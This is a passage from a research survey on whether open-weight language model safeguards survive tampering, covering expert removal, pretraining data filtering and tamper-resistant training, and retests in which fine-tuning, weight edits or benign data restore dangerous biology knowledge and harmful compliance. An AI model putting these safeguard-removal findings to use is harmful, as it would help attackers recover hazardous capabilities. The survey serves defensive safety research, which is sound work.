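
When Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen3.5 model for biology, they kept the copied experts fixed. The method therefore worked in this case more by directing text to the copies and weakening the knowledge elsewhere than by moving that knowledge.

The researchers tested three models of this type, including a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed.

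| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The last row shows how well the removal survives the developer's own fine-tuning. The new experts, attached during that fine-tuning, absorb much of what the model relearns about biology, and removing them takes that away again. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the 63.0% in the row above is a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning after release could restore. Deliberate training on dangerous biology might restore more. REX still did better than RMU in the test that gave 63.0%, but by much less than the gap between 42.8% and 78.3% suggests.

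Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step in the Qwen model and a second model, Intern-S2, but left the effect of removing the new experts intact. The Qwen model's 63.0% after fine-tuning was almost the same as the 62.9% it scored when the experts were removed without the RMU step. For Intern-S2, the two figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. Removal alone had eliminated only about a third of the Qwen model's accuracy above guessing. A Gemma model kept more of the benefit, scoring 55.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 70.2% after removal alone. REX also lasted better on cybersecurity, where fine-tuning without the new experts raised the Qwen model's score from 28.2% to 35.9%, well below the original 57.6%.

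Removing the experts also removed some legitimate knowledge. On ordinary biology and health subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% with REX and 85.8% with only the RMU step. On all other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because dangerous biology depends on a lot of ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues likewise warn that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much.

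### If the complete model leaks

A developer might keep the complete model so that approved users, such as vaccine researchers, can still use its dangerous knowledge. Anyone who stole it would get that knowledge too. When Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts to the cleaned Qwen model, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% with no further training. In Roland and colleagues' models, gradually raising a module's contribution from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model. A thief could recover the ability from either system with almost no work, so A falls almost to zero.

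How much danger a detachable part adds if the model is stolen depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A thief who steals an ordinary model can already remove its refusals easily, so a detachable part adds little danger by comparison. It adds more if the developer would otherwise have trained on well-filtered data, because then there would be no complete version to steal. A developer who chooses a detachable part over filtering therefore accepts a risk of theft in order to serve approved users and to make labelling mistakes less harmful.

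The risk is greater if the developer has also published the reduced model, because a thief then needs only the missing part. In REX, that part is the new experts, which make up 8 of the 264 experts in each layer of the Qwen model, or about 3%. If they leaked, anyone who had downloaded the public model could attach them, and the developer could not recall the downloaded copies. Fine-tuning the public copies might make the stolen experts fit less well, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

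A developer could limit the damage by making the complete model less capable, but that would also make it less useful to approved users. With Shilov and colleagues' default settings, even the complete model was poor at biology, performing like an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Looser masking reduced that loss to 30%. It also left slightly more biology knowledge in the model after deletion, with a loss of 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter.

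The simplest protection is to destroy the detachable part, which removes the risk of theft and any benefit to approved users. A developer using REX would have to finish fine-tuning before destroying the new experts, because the method relies on them to absorb dangerous knowledge during that stage. The developer would need them again to protect later updates in the same way.

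## Is knowledge that was never learned harder to restore?

A model that never learned a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to uncover and no detachable part to steal, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering text on the subject out of the pretraining data. This raises D, the difficulty of suppressing the harm, because developers have to decide what to remove before training starts and can't easily change the decision later. Filtering is worthwhile only if it raises A, the difficulty of restoring the knowledge, by much more than unlearning does.

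### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a guide to what such text looks like, they used 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP biology questions. A language model drew up a list of key terms from these documents, and the filter then worked in two stages:

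1. A simple word search passed every document that contained fewer than two of the terms. More than 90% of documents passed.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, judged the rest. The filter deleted those that it scored as too close to the dangerous subjects.

Since most documents needed only the word search, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

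The researchers tested two versions of the filter. The strong filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier, and removed 8.42% of the main pretraining data. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, when the models trained on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It deleted 4.96% of the documents in that phase, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

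Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, and three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also used a second format, in which the prompt contains only the question and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability.

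On the remaining 868 multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the model trained with the strong filter scored 34.7%, and the one trained with the weak filter scored 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about half of the accuracy above guessing. In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not clearly lower their scores on general tests. However, even the unfiltered model did not know much dangerous biology, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full set of questions. OLMo-2 7B, a public model of similar size, scores 58.3% on the same 868 questions.

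### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the dangerous documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is a better test of whether the knowledge was missing, because the articles can't teach the answers. The circuit-breaking models recovered quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

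Another attack left the weights unchanged and added an optimised disturbance to the activations. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not in the second format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests. This is plausible, because a disturbance fitted to a few dozen questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others. The filtered models were also worse than the circuit-breaking models at resisting prompts that included example questions with correct answers. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against both attacks.

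Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had missed the facts in training but could still read and apply them. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract in this way, but no defence or combination of defences held when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little.

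In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question what the resistance to fine-tuning means. They report that the filtered model's slower recovery can disappear or even reverse when its weights are rewritten in a form that produces the same outputs. They limit this conclusion to their own runs of about 300 updates, so it does not show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

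Rosati and colleagues' theoretical argument is more general. They show that a model can relearn almost immediately even if it meets the kind of standard Deeb and Roger set for successful unlearning, which is that no information about the answers remains in the weights. Suppose a model's last layer ignores its input and always gives the same output. That output contains no information about the right answer, but if the layers below still compute useful features, a single training step may be enough to connect them to the answers. A filtered model could have such features from learning ordinary biology. Removing information therefore prevents attacks that only uncover it, but does not guarantee that teaching it again will be slow.

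### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dangerous facts can also appear in passing in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from short phrases in English web pages. A document filter can remove such passages only by deleting a lot of harmless text around them. Their token-level filter marks individual words and phrases instead. One version, called loss masking, lets the model read the marked tokens but keeps it from learning to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

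They compared document filtering and token filtering on medical text in models of 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' ability in biology. They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about one-thirtieth of the computing to predict medical text as badly as the largest document-filtered model. It would need less than one seven-thousandth to do as badly as the largest model trained with token removal. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

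The advantage was much smaller once an attacker could fine-tune the models. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one. Compared with RMU, document filtering required 1.5 times as much text, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. A 7,000-fold loss in training efficiency describes how little the model learned from the filtered data. Restoring the ability need not take 7,000 times as much work, because the attacker trains on exactly the text that was missing.

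Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, but the model then loses some general ability.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering discards the dangerous documents, but a developer could also use them as examples of what not to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medical text and models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They ranked web documents by medical content, removed the top-ranked 20% of the text, and pretrained normally on the rest. After every 50 normal steps, they added one step that changed the model's weights to make the most medical of the removed documents less probable. These extra steps added only about 2% to the training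 compute.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last three columns show how much each model's loss differed from the unfiltered model's before the attack. For questions, the loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

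| Method | PubMed tokens needed | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

An attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's medical knowledge after DETER as after document filtering, and 9 times as much as after token filtering. DETER also did less damage to biology than token filtering did. RMU made the model slightly worse at medical questions than DETER did, but an attacker could reverse it with a fourteenth as much text.

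The timing of the suppression seems to matter a lot. In the 521-million-parameter model, DETER raised the amount of text needed to restore the knowledge to 13.5 times that for filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of suppression to the finished filtered model, the amount rose to only 1.06 times. Starting DETER 60% of the way through pretraining raised the multiple to 16 but did more damage to biology. The later start had a larger relative advantage in smaller models.

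Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppressing medicine damages features it shares with them. This would fit Sam and colleagues' finding that some safety interventions worked better after an initial phase of training on safe text alone. It would also be a case where a cleaner representation helps the defender without giving the attacker an equally useful target. But Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the models' internal representations, so this is only a possible explanation.

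DETER's advantage over token filtering may also be smaller than it appears in the table. When the attack continued to 16 million tokens, the two methods were about equal on medical questions, although DETER stayed ahead of document filtering. And 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's training data.

### 305 million tokens or 100,000?

The two studies' results on ordinary filtering seem to conflict sharply. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, an attacker fine-tuned the largest filtered model to match the unfiltered one with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. No model could learn medicine from so little text, which suggests that Glarou and Jaggi's test measures something easier than that.

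Glarou and Jaggi's attack ends when the filtered model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. Filtering raised the loss on those papers by only 0.21, and a model could reverse much of that increase by learning their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues instead count how many questions about specific facts the model answers correctly, which it can't do by learning style alone.

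Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. Before the attack, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. Once it had caught up on PubMed text, the difference was 1.54. The model had recovered by the test's standard, but it was no better at answering medical questions. Some of the increase probably came from fine-tuning on long papers, which also made the model slightly worse at questions on other subjects, but the missing medical knowledge had clearly not come back.

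The models also differ in size. The larger had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, while the smaller had about 1 billion and trained on roughly 20 billion. The larger model's 305 million tokens are about 3,000 times the smaller model's 100,000, but only about 110 times as large as a share of pretraining. The subjects differ too. Medicine is much broader than the specialised biology in WMDP, and a filtered model can learn a lot of medical vocabulary from ordinary text. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed an estimated 99% of medical documents, so a weaker filter does not explain the gap.

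Abilities other than predicting text can also be restored cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences rather than text and left out proteins from viruses. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering worsened predictions about viral proteins but barely changed others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the model's ability to predict them, at a computing cost of $47 to $79. A more practical ability, predicting the effects of mutations, cost even less to restore.

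The more expensive recovery used about a billion tokens, by a standard estimate of the computing needed per token. That is more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack, yet the recovery cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on the 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $50. A large token count can therefore make a safeguard look much more expensive to undo than it is.

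Both estimates are for an attacker who already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more, but argue that good data may be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and those are relatively harmless substitutes for truly dangerous data. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how good or how large a truly dangerous dataset would have to be. Filtering does at least mean that the attacker has to supply the missing facts, whereas removing a refusal direction takes harmful requests but no harmful answers, and ten harmless examples can largely undo RMU.

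It is also unclear whether larger models will be harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less text for recovery, relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The second result is more encouraging for developers, but it comes from protein models that all trained on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data.

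### Do knowledge and behaviour need different treatment?

These results seem to conflict with two other findings. Li and colleagues found that adding toxic text to the pretraining data made toxicity easier to suppress, and Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference is between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A specific scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model trained without them is unlikely to infer the fact. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such facts. A model can form an insult from words in harmless training text, so filtering can't remove the ability, and a model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising and avoiding abuse. On this account,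 developers should filter out dangerous knowledge but keep some examples of harmful behaviour.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples. The filtered model and its variants were on average only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and they were much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These results fit the hypothesis and contrast sharply with those for biology. But this is a single comparison between small models, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

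Attempts to replace harmful text with something better also had different results for behaviour and knowledge. Before any instruction tuning, Maini and colleagues' full method, which included explanations, refusals and moral lessons, reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 44% to 11%. Instruction tuning that included refusals then brought compliance close to zero in every model, so the difference between them did not show again until they were later fine-tuned on mathematics.

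O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar for knowledge by adding documents with false information about dangerous biology to the last phase of training. This slowed the attacks slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. Since false documents should not teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. The method's failure suggests that adding related text is riskier when the aim is to keep a model ignorant, but given this possible explanation, it doesn't prove that knowledge and behaviour need different treatment.

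Part of the conflict disappears when the models are compared under the same conditions. Without steering, Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic, so filtering reduced unwanted behaviour just as it reduced unwanted knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models. The toxic data helped only after the developer steered the model or trained it further. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured what their models knew and how quickly they could learn more. They did not ask whether some exposure to dangerous biology would make later unlearning work better.

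DETER's models processed medical documents throughout pretraining, yet they were harder to teach medicine than models that never saw those documents. Exposure can therefore help defenders keep knowledge out of a model too, provided that training suppresses the knowledge in the documents. The timing also matters, since the same kind of suppression added almost no protection when Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the filtered model after pretraining. DETER's results suggest that complete ignorance may not be the most durable defense, even for facts.

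Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily learn to refuse unfamiliar words but has more trouble with familiar words used harmfully. This overlaps with the hypothesis, but their implications differ for dangerous knowledge expressed in everyday language, such as how a particular kind of fraud works. O'Brien and colleagues' account implies that filtering should keep a model from learning the details, while Rathi and Radford's implies that the filtered model might then be hard to train to refuse questions about them. None of these experiments covers such a case, and all the evidence on knowledge comes from biology and medicine, where the vocabulary is unusually distinctive.

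Many harmful requests also involve both knowledge and behaviour. A model that lacks the facts will still use them if someone puts them in the prompt, unless it has learned not to. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data would therefore want the model to recognise it anyway. Circuit breaking worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models even when the prompt supplied the answer, so these models still represented the subject well enough for a later safeguard to work.

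## Does tamper-resistant training hold against longer fine-tuning?

A developer can't filter a finished model's pretraining data, and most safeguards added later can be removed with a short fine-tuning run. Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for such an attack before release, so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or leaves the attacker with a useless model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as making the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few fine-tuning steps. Achieving this would greatly increase A, the difficulty of restoring harmful behaviour.

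### Two aims, four kinds of training

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of these defences. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. Twelve use what the survey calls anchoring, which aims to stop the model from learning to give harmful answers. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn to give them but aims to ruin its general ability in the process.

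The survey also sorts the defences into four templates by the loss each one minimises. Below, θ is the model's weights, and L(align) is a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones.

The first template trains the model to stay safe under small changes:

loss = (largest value of L(align)(θ + δ) for any small change δ) + λL(capability)(θ)

The defence Vaccine disturbs the activations at every layer while the model trains on refusals. This protects the refusals only against changes up to a certain size. Suppose they survive any change smaller than 1, and each step of fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. After 100 steps the total change reaches 1, and the refusals may not survive further training.

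The second template targets the harmful representation. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced a method called RepNoise, which minimises

loss = (loss on harmless text) + α × (distance between harmful activations and random noise) − β × (loss on harmful answers)

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The middle term pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, so that an attacker has less structure to build on. The last term makes harmful answers less likely. Without the middle term, strong attacks made the model as harmful as one with no defence.

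Under the third template, the developer simulates an attack and penalises its success:

loss = L(align)(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack

The best-known example is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). To stop attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge, they ran 750 rounds of training with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. After each round, they adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would do worse. When the penalty R rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to raise that loss only in the first few steps, and the attack then recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead held the attack back for the whole simulated run. The same method can train a model to self-destruct when attacked if R rewards the attacked model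 for failing at ordinary tasks.

The fourth template links harmful learning to general damage without simulating an attack. SEAM, for instance, trains the model so that the gradient of its loss on harmful answers, g(h), points the opposite way from the gradient of its loss on ordinary ones, g(c). A fine-tuning step of size η that reduces the harmful loss then changes the ordinary loss by about

−η (g(h) · g(c))

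If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, an attacker's step of 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by 0.08. This calculation applies only at the released weights, because the gradients change as the attacker trains and nothing keeps them opposed.

Of these examples, only RepNoise always blurs the harmful representation. TAR does so when it is used to restrict knowledge, because the developer first pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random vectors. The version of TAR that protects refusals doesn't include this step. Vaccine and SEAM change how the model responds to disturbance or training, but their losses don't require the model to represent harmful and harmless text similarly.

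Even RepNoise only partly blurs the representation. Linear probes detected harmful text less accurately after it, which makes the model harder for developers to monitor. But harmful and harmless text still separated along one of the two main directions of variation in the last layer. The early layers mattered most to the defence, which gave no protection when Rosati, Wehner and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed during training.

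### The claims of 2024 and the retests

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 10,000 harmful examples, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74 without a defence, but only to 0.12 or 0.13 with the RepNoise defence. The model's general knowledge barely changed. RepNoise also worked against kinds of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. It could fail when the examples came from a different dataset, and training it on harmful questions did not protect against fine-tuning on toxic text. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could still succeed.

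Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, averaged over the attacks, and how TAR affected general knowledge before any attack. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
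|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, though the model's general knowledge score fell by 10.6 points on average. TAR did less to preserve refusals. After tampering, adversarial prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

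Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of the original attacks on the published RepNoise and TAR models. For RepNoise, they used the original code and data and changed only the order of the training examples, which had been the same in every run. At two of the three attack strengths, the most successful of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, three attacks that had failed or only partly worked in the original tests each restored biology accuracy to above 60% in at least one of five runs. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, but each described only one run, and an attacker can try several and keep the best.

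Averaging over attacks hides the same problem. If 20 of 28 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and the other eight restore it to 65%, the average is about 36%. That looks like a success, but an attacker needs only one of the eight. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were variations on the same approach with the same biology data. The paper also reported that a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute largely broke the defence, but did not stress this in its claims. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

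TAR seemed to work partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. The first few updates were so large that they may have damaged the model, and attacks that avoided this instability reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their penalty to make resistance last beyond the first few steps. That resistance held against the attacks they simulated, but much less well against slightly different ones.

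The first published TAR model also had more knowledge of dangerous biology than the standard test measured. It scored about 25% in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack simple and changed only its length. They applied six defences to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (passes through the data). They repeated this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was the average score from StrongREJECT, a model that rates from 0 to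 1 how useful an answer is for a harmful request.

All 72 models were more harmful after three epochs than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). That count includes increases of any size, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. At the highest learning rate on Llama 3.1, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, the defences also did little to delay the rise, which happened during the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

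The results varied more on other models. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) is an anchoring defence that emphasises the safety examples a model forgets most easily, and CTRAP is a self-destructive defence.

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability after attack |
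|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, with harmfulness below 0.07 throughout at every learning rate. However, VAA lowered the model's ability before any attack. Without VAA, the same model started with an ability of 0.664. VAA also did fairly well on Qwen3, where the attack made the model more harmful but reduced its accuracy to about chance, so the attacker would have gained little. CTRAP was supposed to cause that kind of collapse on Zephyr, but the attacked model kept most of its ability.

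Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed. Given the retests of RepNoise and TAR, this suggests that a persistent attacker could do better than these figures, since repeating an attack can only improve its best result. The attack used only harmful examples, so the study does not show whether an attacker could repair a damaged model with ordinary training. The six defences did not include RepNoise, TAR or any defence that blurs harmful representations. The 72 runs are therefore strong evidence against the other three templates but provide no direct evidence about blurring.

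### Why small changes are enough

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to distance. A defence covers only the area around the released weights, or the path of a brief simulated attack, and a longer run takes the model beyond it. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that distance doesn't fully explain the erosion. It fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far the weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights hardly changed (from 0.90 to 0.88). Learning a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. Limiting the movement of activations also failed, as the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% with almost no further drift.

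The two accounts are compatible, because a model could leave the region that a defence trained on and still be close to its original weights. But Lu and colleagues' results suggest that enlarging the protected region a little would not help much. They also restricted training to very narrow, randomly chosen sets of weight changes, and harmful behaviour came back in every trial. If only a few specific weight changes were responsible for harm, random choices should usually have missed them. Refusal may lie mainly along one direction in activation space, as Arditi and colleagues found. But a great many weight changes can apparently stop the model from using that direction, so a defence that blocks a few of them leaves the rest available to an attacker.

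### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker a different advantage, the chance to try many configurations of each attack. It tested 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering, most of which change the weights by fine-tuning. For each model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model looked very harmful, but its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers were probably not much use.

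At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score of each of the 21 models above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model's general knowledge score before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. About 0.08 of that gap came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

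Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. With Booster, SDD and two others, both chat models scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions. Two more defences nearly destroyed the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them easy to make harmful. TAR reduced the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In a smaller test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, so size alone does not seem to help.

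The first round of these tests used each defence's default settings, which may have made some defences look weaker than they are. The researchers therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR, but a full-strength attack still brought every model to 0.82 or higher. The benchmark focuses on refusals, so it does not cover models that lack harmful knowledge because the developer filtered their training data.

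### Was the harmful ability ever removed?

As with unlearning, training on unrelated material can reveal whether an ability is still in the model. Qi and colleagues applied this test to both 2024 defences, RepNoise and TAR. Training on one hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had reported that RepNoise withstood similar attacks, so this result may depend on the details of training. Training the TAR model on ordinary biology text, which covers knowledge the method was supposed to preserve, largely restored its accuracy on dangerous biology.

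RepNoise and this version of TAR both push harmful activations towards noise. This makes the representation harder to read and use, but evidently doesn't remove the weights that could reconstruct it. Many of the unlearning methods discussed earlier fail in the same way. A harmful concept that is poorly represented after this kind of training may therefore be harder for the defender to detect but not much harder for the attacker to recover.

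Kuo and colleagues found that an attacker may not need to train the model. They tested how well TAR and SEAM protect refusal against simple interventions without fine-tuning, such as editing the weights directly to suppress it. Attack success rates were mostly below 10% before the interventions and between 16% and 96% after. These are again the best results from many tries, but a much smaller search achieved most of the effect. SEAM, the weaker of the two defences, did little to stop direct weight edits on the largest model.

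Such edits supply no harmful facts, so the defended models must have kept whatever knowledge they used in their answers. This is not very surprising, because developers had trained these versions to refuse rather than forget. The result shows that models can resist fine-tuning and still be easy to edit, and an attacker would presumably try the easier method first. Kuo and colleagues therefore designed ART, their defence against direct edits, so that developers can add it to existing defences such as these.

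### What a delay is worth

Qi and colleagues compare these defences to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful if an alarm can bring someone in that time. Nobody will interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model, so a delay protects the model only if the attacker can't afford the extra training.

The developer is at a further disadvantage because it has to choose a defence before release and can't change it afterwards, while the attacker can keep training the released weights until the attack works. The developer could simulate longer attacks, but doubling their length in TAR would mean doubling them in each of 750 rounds, while the attacker would double a single run. The defence does extend somewhat beyond the attacks it simulates, since Tamirisa and colleagues trained against 64 steps and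 reported resistance at 500. Still, few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues recommend a check from earlier research on adversarial attacks, which is to keep increasing the attacker's budget and see whether the attack improves.

The measured delays are short. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the fine-tuning steps that models needed to reach 60% on WMDP's biology questions. At the learning rate that worked fastest on an undefended Llama model, it took 10 steps without a defence, 23 after RMU, 33 after RepNoise and 66 after TAR. TAR made the attack more than six times as long, but 66 steps is well within the 500 that its developers assumed an attacker could run. A model trained on filtered data lasted longest, at 126 steps. That is far short of the 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues'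 tests, which again suggests that step counts depend heavily on how the attacker trains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also reports that attackers have consistently undone the best methods within dozens of steps, and that models tend to lose much of their knowledge and fluency under methods that last longer.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also asked how long a delay could be in principle. For the best training methods that use only gradients, and under simplifying assumptions, the number of steps needed is roughly

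k ≈ d√(2L/ε)

where d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, ε is how close the attacker has to get, and L is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope can change. A pretrained model is already close to its harmful versions, so a defender can do little about d. Raising L is more promising. If L is 10,000 times larger, training takes about 100 times as many steps.

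The SpecDef method greatly enlarges parts of certain weight matrices and adds other matrices that cancel the effect on the model's output. The model behaves almost exactly as before, but at strong enough settings, every ordinary fine-tuning run tested broke the model. SpecDef does not change the representation of harm. It also affects harmful and harmless training alike, so people with good reasons to adapt the model would face the same obstacle.

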